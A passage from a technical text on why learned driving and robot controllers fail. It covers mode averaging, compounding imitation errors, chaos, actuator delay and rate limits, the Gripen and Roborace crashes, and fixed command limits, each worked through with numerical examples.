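Policies that copy human driving have a similar problem even when the state is exactly the same, because people make different choices. Suppose a traffic light turns yellow when the stopping car is 50 m from the line at 20 m/s. Half of the recorded drivers brake at 4 m/s² and half keep their speed. A network that minimises the average squared error will request m, the value that minimises

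½(m − 4)² + ½(m − 0)².

The error is smallest at m = 2, the average of the two real choices, where it is 4. Either real choice gives an error of 8. A car that brakes at 2 m/s² doesn't stop before the line, but crosses it at 14 m/s, later than the drivers who kept going. *Autoregressive End-to-End Planning with Time-Invariant Spatial Alignment and Multi-Objective Policy Refinement* (2025) describes this problem, called mode averaging, as a limitation of every driving planner that fits a single trajectory in this way.

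But averaging isn't always harmful. *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models* (Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger, 2023) studied networks that copied an automated expert in the driving simulator CARLA. The expert used only four target speeds, 0, 7, 18 and 29 km/h, but a network that predicted future positions drove at every speed in between. It slowed down when its predictions were uncertain, for example when a cyclist might cut in.

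The researchers then separated the path from the speed and had the network assign a probability to each of the four speeds. The car could use either the most likely speed or the average weighted by probability. For instance, if 29 km/h has a probability of 70% and 0 km/h has a probability of 30%, the average is about 20 km/h.

| Output | Collisions with vehicles per km | Collisions with static objects per km | Driving score (0 to 100) |
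|---|---|---|---|
| Future positions | 0.70 | 0.10 | 49 |
| Path and most likely speed | 1.25 | 0.03 | 40 |
| Path and average speed | 0.83 | 0.02 | 50 |

Choosing the most likely speed caused about 50% more collisions with vehicles than averaging the possible speeds did. A speed between two sensible speeds is often sensible too, and gives the car more time than the faster one would, but a path between two safe paths may lead into an obstacle. According to *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026), leading methods in CARLA now separate path and speed.

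### Outputs with several options

Many recent driving networks produce a set of candidate trajectories and score them, instead of producing just one. *Designing Versatile Samples for Learned Trajectory Scoring* (2026) gives two reasons for the change. A single output can't represent several reasonable choices, and it gives engineers no alternatives to compare it with.

The planner in *CoSel* (2026) selects from a fixed list of paths combined with speed profiles. The list is dense enough that the closest candidate is usually within 0.06 m of what the expert driver did, and within 0.23 m in 99% of the training frames. Because each candidate is a complete manoeuvre, the planner never averages a left manoeuvre with a right one. But it scores the candidates using only the car's own input, so it may discard the right response to a hazard that doesn't appear in that input. *CoSel* therefore builds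 a shortlist from the candidates left after the earlier scoring rounds, and always adds a profile that stops the car.

Diffusion policies, another approach, refine random numbers into a command over several steps. Different random numbers can in principle lead to different manoeuvres, which is partly why engineers adopted these policies, but experiments suggest that they rarely do. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) tested flow policies, a close relative, on 28 sets of tasks. In one task, a robot had to push a T-shaped block and could go round it equally well on either side. When they sampled many commands from the same symmetrical position, all the commands led to the same side.

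In another test, the policy executed the average of 64 sampled actions. If the samples had included both left and right actions, the average should have failed. Success fell only from 97% to 95% in the pushing task, from 99% to 97% in a kitchen task and from 80% to 76% when the robot hung up a tool.

*Immiscible Diffusion Policy* (2026) reports an even more direct test, in which every batch of training data contained equal numbers of clockwise and anticlockwise pushes. Each of ten training runs produced a policy that almost always turned the block in one direction, but the direction differed between runs. Committing to one direction avoids the collision that averaging the two would cause. But the direction couldn't have been predicted from the data, and retraining the same network might reverse it, so an engineer who has tested one version can't assume that the next will turn the block the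 same way.

This ambiguity arises only at certain moments. *MARS Policy* (2026) observes that a robot needs several options at a few decision points and can follow a single course for the rest of the task. Testers can therefore concentrate on those points, using closely spaced starting conditions instead of random ones.

### Small copying errors can grow

A policy trained to imitate an expert can drift from the expert's behaviour even when there is only one good choice. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that this can happen under conditions that look almost ideal. The expert always gives the same command in the same state, and both its commands and the dynamics vary smoothly. The learner receives n recorded demonstrations, each H steps long, but doesn't know the dynamics and can't practise or ask the expert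 for more.

They also assume that the system is exponentially stable, meaning that it forgets disturbances quickly. If two copies of the system start in different states x₁ and x′₁ and receive commands u and u′, the gap between them satisfies

|x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}| ≤ C·ρ^t·|x₁ − x′₁| + C·Σ_{k≤t} ρ^{t−k}·|u_k − u′_k|,

where C is a constant and ρ is below 1. With C = 1, ρ = 0.9 and identical commands, a gap of 1 shrinks to at most 0.35 after ten steps. Simchowitz and colleagues require this stability both when the expert controls the system and when the system simply follows a fixed list of commands.

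Let ε be the error that a good learner can achieve on the expert's own demonstrations. The theorem covers learned policies that are smooth, depend only on the current state, and either have no randomness or add the same kind of noise everywhere. For any method that produces such policies, at least one problem in the family the researchers constructed leads to an error in operation of at least

c·min(1.05^H·ε, 1/(M·L²)).

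Here c is a constant, L limits how steeply the learned command can vary with the state, and M limits how quickly that slope can change. The factor 1.05^H is about 11 after 50 steps, 130 after 100 and 17,000 after 200. A controller that acts 20 times a second takes 200 steps in 10 s.

More data reduces ε, but slowly. In one version of the problem, ε is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of demonstrations, so offsetting a factor of 130 takes about 17,000 times as many demonstrations. The result also applies to reinforcement learning from recorded data, as long as the learner never tries its policy on the system. But it is a worst case, and most copied controllers may do much better.

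#### Why discrete actions are easier to copy

If an expert chooses between a few settings, a learned copy can match it exactly. Suppose a copy of an on/off braking rule has a 0.1% chance of picking the wrong setting at each step along the expert's route. Over 100 steps, it has at most a 10% chance of ever leaving that route, and until its first mistake it is in exactly the same state as the expert. Errors in such problems grow at most polynomially with the number of steps.

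A controller that learns to copy continuous commands is usually slightly wrong at every step. It might request 4.01 m/s² instead of 4, which puts the car in a slightly different state, where the next command is slightly wrong too. Simchowitz and colleagues show that a learned function's average error can approach zero with more data while its chance of an exact match stays at zero. Rounding commands to a grid doesn't solve this, because the rounding error can also grow from step to step.

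#### The proof: two systems with identical demonstrations

The core of the proof is a pair of systems that the learner can't tell apart. Each has two state variables, p and q, and two commands, u₁ and u₂. With one choice of the paper's parameter, the systems are:

- System A: p′ = 1.2p + 0.3q + u₁ and q′ = −0.3p + 0.6q + u₂
- System B: p′ = −0.95p + 0.3q + u₁ and q′ = 0.6q + u₂

Systems A and B are both stable without control. In the relevant demonstrations p is always 0, and both experts choose u₁ = −0.3q and u₂ = 0, so the recordings look identical. Only when p isn't 0 do the experts differ: the expert for A adds −1.2p to u₁, and the expert for B adds +0.95p. Each expert brings p back to 0 in one step in its own system.

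The learner must choose a response a·p without knowing which system it controls. Each step multiplies p by 1.2 + a in system A and by a − 0.95 in system B. The best compromise is a = −0.125, which gives multipliers of 1.075 and −1.075, so any error in p grows by 7.5% per step in both systems. After 50 steps, the error is about 37 times as large.

A separate part of the construction supplies the initial error in p, using a curved function that no learner can copy exactly from a finite number of examples. Sending no commands would keep both systems stable, but it wouldn't match the demonstrations. The instability therefore comes from the copy's own corrective commands. In a simulation of this kind of problem, ordinary imitation got worse in operation while its error on held-out demonstrations kept falling. Random commands eventually did better than every learned policy.

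Similarity to a human driver can be a poor guide to safety, as with the openpilot policies described earlier. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) examined a driving model in a simulator built from real recordings. The model's plans were closer to the human path in drives that ended in a collision (a median of 1.2 m away) than in completed drives (2.0 m).

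### Ways around the lower bound

The proof fails if the learner can identify which system it is in or avoid reacting to p at every step. A policy with memory could infer the right correction from how p changed after its first command. Randomness that depends on the state can also help. A policy that chooses at random between two opposite corrections will eventually pick the right one and bring the error to zero, although the error may grow a lot first. Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that diffusion policies benefit from their more complex randomness, and in their simulation a diffusion policy did better than ordinary imitation.

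Pan and colleagues also found that flow policies outperformed ordinary networks when the expert acted without randomness. In the tool-hanging task, flow policies succeeded 72% of the time and ordinary networks 64%. They attribute the advantage to refining the command in several steps and adding noise during training, because a two-step policy that ran without randomness performed about as well as the full method.

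These exceptions apply only to systems that are stable without feedback. When the dynamics may be unstable, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound that grows as 2^H, up to a cap, for every policy learned only from the expert's recordings.

#### Demonstrations that include mistakes

Data from a wider range of states help in both cases. If the demonstrations had included states where p wasn't 0, the learner could have seen which correction the expert used. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that when the expert's states are spread widely enough, the error of ordinary imitation grows only in proportion to the number of steps.

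In *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) add noise to an expert's commands as the machine carries them out, but record the commands the expert intended. The learner then sees how the expert recovers without copying the noise. They also keep some demonstrations free of noise, because training only on noisy ones would shift the policy away from the expert's normal path.

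Steering randomly on a public road to collect data would be risky, but a simulator or a shifted camera can produce a similar effect. Jaeger and colleagues added images from a camera that they moved and turned at random, and corrected the recorded path to match. Collisions with static objects fell from 0.55 to 0.10 per kilometre.

#### Action chunking

With action chunking, a policy predicts several commands at once and executes them before it measures the state again. Zhang and colleagues prove that if the system is stable without feedback, long enough chunks keep the policy's errors from growing exponentially. The policy can't react to its own errors during a chunk, so the system's stability has time to shrink them.

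Suppose that each new decision can triple an existing error, and that the error shrinks by 10% per step between decisions. A chunk of 11 steps reduces the error overall, because 3 × 0.9¹¹ ≈ 0.94. Even if each decision multiplied the error by nine, 21 steps would be enough. The proof applies only if the policy executes these steps, not if it predicts a chunk and uses only the first command.

A robot arm often meets the stability condition because an inner controller holds each commanded position. A car's steering does not meet it, because a 1° heading error at 20 m/s moves the car sideways by 0.35 m every second until something corrects it.

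In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found that the benefit of action chunking doesn't always depend on executing commands without using new observations. They compared chunking with a policy that makes a new decision at every step but uses an observation from several steps earlier. They also tested a version that picks the delay at random each time. The table shows success rates on simulated robot-arm tasks.

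| Tasks | One step at a time | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 (90 tasks) | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Fitting a square nut | 69.0% | 85.4% | 80.8% | 82.4% |
| Hanging a tool | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

The proposed explanation has three parts. People often pause before changing direction, and an older observation is a better guide to when the pause should end than the current one. Older states also contain less accumulated error. A chunking policy also learns to predict each command from many different delays, which has some of the benefits of averaging several networks. On a real robot arm, with 50 trials for each of three tasks, the random-delay version matched or exceeded chunking.

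Both methods improve stability by making the controller slower to respond. At 20 decisions per second, a controller with a ten-step chunk or delay can be acting on information that is half a second old. A robot arm reaching for a carrot can tolerate that, but a car at 20 m/s travels 10 m in that time and could hit a pedestrian who steps out. Success rates on tasks where little else moves therefore don't show that the same delay is safe in traffic.

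### Chaos in the controlled system

Even a policy that nobody copied from an expert can magnify small differences. The maximal Lyapunov exponent, λ₁, measures how fast two nearly identical runs separate. If δ₀ is the gap between them at the start and δ_t the gap after t steps, then

λ₁ = lim (1/t)·ln(|δ_t|/|δ₀|),

for a vanishingly small initial gap and a very long run. A negative value means that the runs converge, and a positive value means that they separate exponentially. The Lipschitz constant in the section on learned models limits the growth in any single step, whereas λ₁ gives the average growth with the controller in charge.

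A system with several state variables has one Lyapunov exponent for each independent direction. If the largest exponent, λ₁, is positive but the sum of all the exponents is negative, nearby runs separate but stay within a limited region. Such a system is chaotic, so long-term forecasts of its exact motion fail even though it contains no randomness.

In *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Young and Pugeault (2024) measured these exponents on seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. The simplest were moving a point mass and two tasks with a pole on a cart. In the others, a two-legged walker had to stand, walk or run, and a cheetah had to run. They trained three policies per task with each of three algorithms (SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3). Only Dreamer V3 learns a world model.

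On the three simple tasks, small disturbances died out with SAC and TD3, while Dreamer V3 was mildly chaotic. All three algorithms produced chaotic motion with the walker and the cheetah. In one test, changing the starting angle of a walker's torso by 0.0005 degrees led to clearly different motion after about 50 steps and a noticeably different total reward.

Young and Pugeault added a penalty to Dreamer V3's training to reduce the chaos. The world model predicts three plausible futures from each state, and the penalty grows with the difference between them. The exponents below come from their study. The number of steps is calculated from ln(1/0.0001)/λ₁, the time a gap of 0.0001 would take to grow to 1 at the average rate.

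| Task | λ₁ per step, without penalty | λ₁ per step, with penalty | Steps, without penalty | Steps, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker standing | 0.169 | 0.065 | 55 | 141 |
| Walker walking | 0.161 | 0.141 | 57 | 66 |
| Walker running | 0.135 | 0.111 | 68 | 83 |
| Cheetah running | 0.034 | 0.028 | 273 | 325 |

The penalty slowed the divergence, but λ₁ became negative only for the point mass, and it rose on one of the cart tasks. Rewards stayed about the same on most tasks. When the researchers added noise to the observations, the penalty improved performance on four of six tasks and made little difference on the other two.

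More accurate sensors extend forecasts of a chaotic system only slightly. For the walking task without the penalty, measuring the starting state ten times as accurately extends the forecast by ln(10)/0.161, or about 14 steps.

### Unpredictable motion and danger

A walking robot may be completely out of step between two runs after a few seconds, yet stay upright in both. Its exact position is unpredictable, but a forecast that it won't fall could still be correct. Chaos becomes dangerous when the chaotic motion can include falls or collisions. Young and Pugeault's results suggest this is a real concern, because some tiny disturbances greatly reduced the reward of a walker that did well on average.

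Stable motion can be dangerous too. When its brakes deliver 70% of each request, the stopping car overruns the line by 2.1 m if it starts braking 50 m away, and by 2.0 m if it starts 51 m away. The 1 m difference at the start shrinks to 10 cm, so the result is easy to predict, but the car ends up in the junction in both cases.

The right measure therefore depends on the safety claim:

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it |
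|---|---|
| The machine will be at a particular place in 10 s | The Lyapunov exponent and the accuracy of the starting measurement |
| It will stay upright, in its lane or short of the line | How often and how far it crosses that limit, or a proof that it can't |
| A small sensor error won't change the command much | How steeply the command varies with the state, particularly where the best choice changes |
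| A copied policy will drive as safely as the expert | Tests in which the policy's own commands determine what it meets next |

Chaos also makes accidents harder to investigate. If a log records the state to within 0.0001, a simulation of the walking robot started from that state may follow a different course after about 57 steps. The simulation might show no fall even if the robot fell, so investigators would need to run it from many slightly different starting states and count how many runs end in a fall.

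## Delay, limits and wear in the physical actuator

The examples so far have mostly assumed that the brakes respond as soon as the controller sends a request. In a real car, a computer first has to process the sensor data, a network has to carry the request to the brakes, and brake pressure has to build up, all of which takes time. The car may also slow less than the controller requested, because the brakes deliver too little force or the tyres lack grip.

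### From a brake request to force at the tyres

Yu, Hu and colleagues, in *Building the Computing System for Autonomous Micromobility Vehicles*, measured the delays between a new event and the actuators' response on commercial driverless pods and shuttles with a top speed of 20 mph. The computer took 164 ms on average to issue a command, and 740 ms in the worst case. The CAN bus, the network that carries commands to the actuators, added about 1 ms, and the mechanical parts took another 19 ms to start reacting. At a typical speed of 5.6 m/s, the vehicle could stop for an object 5 m away with the average computing time, but needed 8.3 m in the worst case. As a backup, radar and sonar can trigger the actuators without the main computer, which lets the vehicle stop for an object 4.1 m away.

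Passing messages between programs can take longer than the calculations. *A Faster and More Reliable Middleware for Autonomous Driving Systems* (He and Shi, 2025) reports that a full-size vehicle running Autoware took 522 ms on average to get from perception to a decision, including 369 ms for passing messages. Letting the programs share memory directly cut the total to 290 ms. On a much smaller vehicle, *A Hardware-Partitioned micro-ROS Mini-Vehicle for Operator-Supervised Neural Driving* (2026) reports a median of 59.5 ms from camera image to motor signal. The neural network used only 2.5 ms of that, so a faster network would hardly have reduced the delay.

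The table applies these computing delays to the stopping car, which is travelling at 20 m/s when its sensors detect the line 50 m ahead.

| Delay before braking | Distance covered | Steady braking then needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 4.0 m/s² |
| 164 ms | 3.3 m | 4.3 m/s² |
| 290 ms | 5.8 m | 4.5 m/s² |
| 522 ms | 10.4 m | 5.1 m/s² |
| 740 ms | 14.8 m | 5.7 m/s² |

Brake force then builds up gradually. To simulate emergency braking, *Real-Time GPU-Accelerated Monte Carlo Evaluation of Safety-Critical AEB Systems Under Uncertainty* (2026) uses a first-order lag,

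a′ = (u − a)/T,

where u is the requested deceleration, a is the actual one and T is a time constant. The brakes reach 63% of a new request after T seconds and 95% after 3T. With T = 0.2 s, a full stop from 20 m/s takes 28.8 m instead of 25 m.

According to Brembo, conventional brakes take 300 to 500 ms to lock the wheels, while its electronically controlled system takes as little as 100 ms (Vehicle Dynamics International, *Brembo updates brake by wire system for 100ms response*). Faster brakes reduce stopping distance proportionally less than they reduce the time to lock, because braking force builds up during only a short part of the stop. In simulations, a newer brake layout cut the time to lock by 30.8% but the stopping distance by only 5.89% (Savi, Garosio and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmark of Conventional and By-Wire Brake System Layouts for Electric Vehicle Applications*).

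Delays can also differ widely between actuators on the same vehicle. On a small robot car, *DART* (2024) measured a delay of about 0.15 s for the steering and 0.01 s for the throttle. A planner that assumes the same delay for both will mistime manoeuvres that combine steering and throttle.

### Saturation, rate limits and dead zones

An actuator saturates when it reaches its limit. Saturation leaves an error uncorrected, and it can also cause a new one if the controller adds up past errors, as a PID controller does. Suppose a car is 3 m/s too fast for 2 s while its brakes are already at their limit. The accumulated error grows to 6 m, and if the controller multiplies it by 1 per second squared, it adds 6 m/s² to its braking command. That extra braking command remains after the car reaches the right speed, so the car slows too much. Engineers call this wind-up. The brake-pressure controller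 in *Longitudinal Control for Autonomous Racing with Combustion Engine Vehicles* (2025) includes a mechanism against it.

A rate limit restricts how fast an actuator's output can change. If deceleration can rise by at most 20 m/s² each second, the brakes need 0.4 s to go from zero to 8 m/s². The limit hardly affects small adjustments, so gentle tests may not reveal it.

A dead zone is a range of commands that have no effect. In tests of a full-size car, *Low Cost, Open-Source Testbed to Enable Full-Sized Automated Vehicle Research* (2017) found that very small brake-pedal commands did not change the deceleration. In a dead zone, a controller may keep raising its command until the brakes suddenly respond. It may then brake too hard, release, and start again.

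### How delay causes oscillation

With a delay, a controller keeps correcting an error that it has already removed. Let e be the difference between a car's speed and its target. Suppose the controller changes the speed in proportion to the error it measured τ seconds ago:

e′(t) = −k·e(t − τ)

The gain k sets how strongly the controller reacts to an error in speed. Without a delay, any positive k brings the error smoothly to zero, and a larger k does so faster. If the actuator responds late, too large a k makes the speed swing back and forth around its target.

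At the limit of stability, the swings neither grow nor shrink, so e has the form cos(ωt). As *Nonlinear Oscillatory Response of Automated Vehicle Car-following* (2025) explains, a delay leaves the size of such a wave unchanged but shifts its phase by ωτ. Substituting the wave into the equation gives

−ω·sin(ωt) = −k·cos(ωt − ωτ).

The two sides are equal at every moment when ωτ = π/2 and ω = k. The limit is therefore kτ = π/2, and at that limit each full swing lasts 4τ. The swings die out if kτ is below π/2 and grow if it is above.

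A smoothly shrinking error, exp(−st), solves the equation if k = s·exp(−sτ). The right-hand side is largest at s = 1/τ, where it equals 1/(eτ) and e is now Euler's number, about 2.718. A solution without oscillation therefore exists only if kτ is at most 1/e, or about 0.37.

With a delay of 0.3 s, the loop is stable for k below about 5.2 per second and does not oscillate for k up to about 1.2 per second. The table shows what happens when the controller starts to act on a car that has been travelling 1 m/s too fast.

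| Gain k (per second) | First swing below the target speed | Next swing above it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | none |
| 2 | 0.12 m/s | 0.01 m/s |
| 3 | 0.40 m/s | 0.15 m/s |
| 5 | 1.00 m/s | 0.94 m/s |
| 6 | 1.30 m/s | 1.57 m/s |

A gain of 5 is technically stable, but the car would lurch for many seconds. If the delay rose from 0.3 to 0.4 s, the same gain would make the swings grow.

A neural network's gain is how steeply its command changes with its input, and it can vary from one input to another. The gain is high where, for example, a small change in measured speed causes a large change in braking. Training in a simulator without delay does not discourage high gain.

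Engineers can lower the gain, which slows the response, or predict the state at the moment the command will take effect. *Platooning of Heterogeneous Vehicles with Actuation Delays* (2024) used such a prediction on a real vehicle and effectively compensated for its delay. Prediction depends on good estimates of the delay and the vehicle's response, so a change in either can bring the oscillation back.

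### The Saab Gripen: rate limits in a fighter aircraft

A rate limit also causes delay, and the delay grows with the size of the command. Suppose an aircraft's control surface can turn by at most 60° per second, and the pilot's commands swing it back and forth once a second. If the commands swing by 9° to either side, the surface can follow them. At 20°, it lags by about 41° of the 360° cycle, and at 40°, it lags by 68°, or almost 0.2 s. A pilot who reacts to a slow response by moving the stick further makes the response even later.

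The Gripen, a Swedish fighter, is aerodynamically unstable and needs constant computer corrections to fly. Flight-control systems for such aircraft typically have a phase margin of 45°, according to Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson (1996), engineers at Saab, the Gripen's manufacturer. The phase margin is the extra phase lag that would bring the loop to the edge of instability, and the 41° in the example would use up nearly all of it. Saab had put rate limits in the software to keep the hydraulic actuators from reaching their physical rate limits, but a software limit also adds phase lag when the commanded rate exceeds it.

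On 8 August 1993, a Gripen crashed during an air show in Stockholm. Australian Aviation's *Controls Caused Gripen Crash* reports that the aircraft was finishing a turn at 285 km/h and a height of about 280 m when its nose suddenly dropped. The pilot tried to correct, but the aircraft did not respond properly. It rolled, pitched up and stalled, and the pilot ejected.

FlightGlobal reports that extreme stick movements could saturate flight computers running earlier software. This saturation and the limited speed of the control surfaces delayed the aircraft's response and led to pilot-induced oscillations, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's late responses reinforce each other. FlightGlobal attributes the loss of two aircraft to this problem. Saab later added 11 filters that limit stick movements when the surfaces approach their maximum speed.

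The National Academies' *Aviation Safety and Pilot Control* (1997) classifies the 1993 Gripen crash as a non-oscillatory case of the same kind of harmful interaction between pilot and aircraft, so a pilot can lose control without repeated swings. The study avoids the term "pilot-induced" because most severe cases result from flaws in the aircraft's design. The Gripen's controller didn't use machine learning, but a learned controller that sends large, fast commands to a rate-limited actuator has the same problem.

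### Smoothing learned commands

Learned policies often change their commands rapidly. Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, found this even in a very simple, noise-free problem where the ideal command equalled the error. Standard algorithms instead learned something close to an on/off rule, which kept overshooting.

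Their remedy, CAPS, subtracts two penalties from the training objective:

J_CAPS = J − λ_T·|π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})| − λ_S·|π(s_t) − π(s̄_t)|

Here J is the original objective, π(s) is the command in state s, and s̄_t is a randomly disturbed copy of s_t. The first penalty, weighted by λ_T, discourages changes in the command from one step to the next. The second, weighted by λ_S, discourages different commands in similar states, which lowers the policy's gain and its response to sensor noise.

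Mysore and colleagues trained policies in simulation to control a drone's rotation, then tested them on the real drone. They compared the policies with a conventional PID controller and with Neuroflight, an earlier learned controller whose designers had used the reward to encourage smooth commands.

| Controller on the real drone | Average tracking error | Average current |
|---|---|---|
| PID | 5.0°/s | 8.1 A |
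| Neuroflight | 5.2°/s | 22.9 A |
| First penalty only | 7.8°/s | 7.6 A |
| Second penalty only | 14.9°/s | 4.6 A |
| Both penalties (CAPS) | 9.3°/s | 4.9 A |

CAPS cut the current by almost 80% compared with Neuroflight, reducing heating and wear in the motors. All ten CAPS policies were fit to fly. The drone followed the pilot's commands less accurately, although the researchers considered the error acceptable. For a car, the same trade-off could mean a smoother but later emergency stop.

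Later work tries to avoid this drawback. *Gradient-based Regularization for Action Smoothness in Robotic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that penalising every change too strongly keeps a policy from producing the precise command patterns that a task requires. Its method penalises zigzags instead, so a policy can still make a large, steady change. In two pattern-following tests, the method scored −14.3 and −14.2, compared with −18.6 and −20.7 for CAPS (higher is better).

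Filters cause delay, although adding one after training looks simpler. A moving average over the last 11 commands, for example, delays a steadily changing signal by five steps. When Mysore and colleagues added filters to a policy trained without them, two types caused minor overshoot and oscillation, and a third caused complete loss of control. Training with the filter in place worked on Xu and Tran's cart, but Mysore and colleagues did not get it to work on their drone.

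### Learned models of the actuator

Another remedy is to include the real actuator's behaviour in the training simulator. Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019) did this for the four-legged robot ANYmal in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*. Each of ANYmal's 12 joints has a motor that acts through a spring, and there are several layers of software and electronics between the command and the torque.

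The researchers moved the legs at many different speeds and recorded the joints 400 times a second, collecting over a million samples in less than four minutes. They then trained a small neural network to predict each joint's torque from its current velocity and position error and the values of both 0.01 and 0.02 seconds earlier. This short history lets the network infer delays and internal states that no sensor measures.

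The actuator model's average torque error on held-out data was 0.74 N·m, compared with 3.55 N·m for an ideal actuator that responds instantly. On data recorded while learned policies were walking, the errors rose to 0.97 and 5.74 N·m. The model was less accurate for the commands that the policies chose, but still far more accurate than the ideal actuator.

Hwangbo and colleagues trained one policy with the learned actuator model, one with the ideal actuator, and one with a hand-built physics model they had tuned for over a week. Under the policies trained with the ideal and hand-built models, the real robot's legs shook violently and it fell before completing a step. Under the policy trained with the learned model, it walked for five minutes without a failure. With a separate policy for fast running, the robot reached 1.5 m/s, 25% above its previous record, while using the full 40 N·m of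 torque and the maximum joint speed.

The policies also tolerated some wear and changes to the hardware. They worked for more than three months without retraining, even though the researchers added about 2 kg of equipment and fitted a drive with a spring three times as stiff. This doesn't show that they would tolerate a failing actuator. The method assumes that the joints don't affect one another's actuators, which may be wrong for hydraulic actuators that share a pressure supply.

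The off-road vehicle of Gibson and colleagues, described earlier, also relies on learned actuator models.

### Late plans and jumps between action chunks

Computing an action with a large robot policy often takes longer than the time between commands. Vision-language-action models (VLAs), which turn camera images and written instructions into robot motions, therefore often use the action chunking described earlier. If the computation takes δ seconds and the robot needs a command every Δt seconds, a new chunk arrives about δ/Δt steps late. At 50 commands per second, a 120 ms computation makes the chunk six steps late.

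A robot arm can pause until the new chunk is ready. If it instead continues with the old chunk, the new one may not fit the motion already under way. For example, the old chunk might steer the arm above an obstacle and the new one below it. Switching then causes a sudden jump, and averaging the two can steer the arm into the obstacle, as in the earlier steering examples.

*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) proposes real-time chunking, in which the policy computes a new chunk of commands while the robot executes the old one. The new chunk has to begin with the commands the robot will carry out during the computation. Later commands should also stay close to the old chunk, but less strictly with each step, so the policy can still respond to new observations. The method estimates the computation delay as the longest it has recently recorded.

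The researchers tested real-time chunking on a two-armed robot in 480 trials of six tasks, including lighting a candle with a match and plugging in a network cable. They also added 100 or 200 ms of delay. With real-time chunking, the robot completed tasks at about the same rate under either delay, whereas when it paused between chunks, it became steadily slower as the delay increased. With the added delays, averaging overlapping chunks made the robot oscillate so strongly that its protective stop shut it down.

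Agouzoul (2026), in *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models*, found real-time chunking less robust to delay in simulated robot-arm tasks with a different VLA. Its success rate fell from about 75% without delay to 20% with a delay of 20 steps. A small extra network that corrected every command using the latest observation did better at long delays, with its success rate falling from about 70% to 58%. Agouzoul suggests that real-time chunking may suffer when the robot executes long chunks. The models and tasks also differed, so the two studies don't directly contradict each other.

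Delays of this length can occur in practice. Agouzoul estimates that, at 50 commands per second, a well-known VLA would be two steps late on a computer inside the robot and 13 steps late on a slow cloud server over 4G. A car at 20 m/s would travel about 5 m in the 273 ms the cloud server takes.

Smooth commands can still be late. *FASTER* (2026) observes that most real-time methods for VLAs improve the transition between chunks but not reaction time. *F2F-AP* (2026) notes that smoothing does not stop a robot from lagging behind a moving scene, so its method has the policy predict what the scene will look like when the commands take effect.

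### Invalid values

Software can also send an actuator a value that isn't a valid command. In October 2020, a driverless car in the Roborace competition turned right as soon as it started and drove into a wall. One of the team's engineers explained the fault on Reddit, and AudiMan2011 reproduced the full account in the forum thread *RoboRace*.

During an earlier lap with a human driver, a brief spike in the controller's inputs had turned the steering command into NaN, or "not a number", the value programs use for undefined results such as zero divided by zero. The team's checks handled only ordinary numbers, so they let NaN through. The CAN bus could not represent NaN and transmitted it as a very large number, which locked the steering fully to the right. When the car later started driving itself, its planned path was correct and its controller issued commands to steer left, but the steering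 no longer responded.

Before the crash, the fault was visible on the monitors as a NaN among about 1,500 other values, according to the engineer quoted in *Here's Why That Autonomous Race Car Crashed Straight Into a Wall* (Stumpf, 2020). Operators usually looked only at the warning indicators, which were all green.

Under a common programming rule, any greater-than or less-than comparison with NaN is false, so a check that rejects steering angles above the maximum or below the minimum lets NaN through. Accepting only angles between the minimum and maximum keeps NaN out.

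Neither check detects a plausible number in the wrong unit. Suppose the stopping car's controller requests a deceleration of 4 m/s², but the brake software reads it as 4 km/h per second. The car slows at only 1.1 m/s². Feedback raises the request, but even the maximum request of 8 m/s² would produce only 2.2 m/s², so the car would overrun the line by at least 40 m.

A wrong sign is worse, because feedback then increases the error. In the equation above, with no delay and k = 1 per second, a speed error of 1 m/s would shrink to 0.05 m/s in 3 s with the correct sign, but grow to 20 m/s with the wrong one. Software can detect both faults by comparing the requested deceleration with the measured one, but it must allow for the brakes' normal delay before raising an alarm.

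## Fixed limits on braking, acceleration and steering

Engineers can put a check between the controller and the actuator to catch bad commands, whatever caused them. The simplest check compares each command with fixed limits on its size and on how fast it may change. It needs no model of the car or the road, and it works the same way whether the controller is a one-line formula or a neural network. The designer chooses these limits, usually well below the actuator's physical limits.

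Suppose the designer of the stopping car chooses a maximum deceleration A and a maximum jerk J. The controller now requests u, and the previous command, one time step Δt ago, was p. The check calculates

u₁ = min(max(u, 0), A)

new command = min(max(u₁, p − J·Δt), p + J·Δt)

The first line limits the size of the command and the second limits how fast it changes. With A = 7 m/s², J = 5 m/s³ and steps of 0.1 s, a sudden request for 8 m/s² produces commands of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 m/s² and so on, reaching 7 m/s² after 1.4 s.

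A single wrong value therefore has little effect, and a policy that flips between the extremes can't jolt the car. But the check treats necessary and needless braking alike, so it also weakens a real emergency stop. These are the calculated stopping distances from 20 m/s:

| Maximum deceleration | Maximum jerk | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s² | no limit | 25.0 m |
| 7 m/s² | no limit | 28.6 m |
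| 7 m/s² | 20 m/s³ | 32.0 m |
| 7 m/s² | 5 m/s³ | 42.0 m |
| 3.5 m/s² | no limit | 57.1 m |
| 3.5 m/s² | 2.5 m/s³ | 70.9 m |

Lowering the maximum deceleration from 8 to 7 m/s² adds less than 4 m to the stopping distance, while a jerk limit of 5 m/s³ adds another 13 m. With a maximum of 3.5 m/s², the car crosses a line 50 m away at about 7 m/s even if it starts braking at once.

### The Tempe crash

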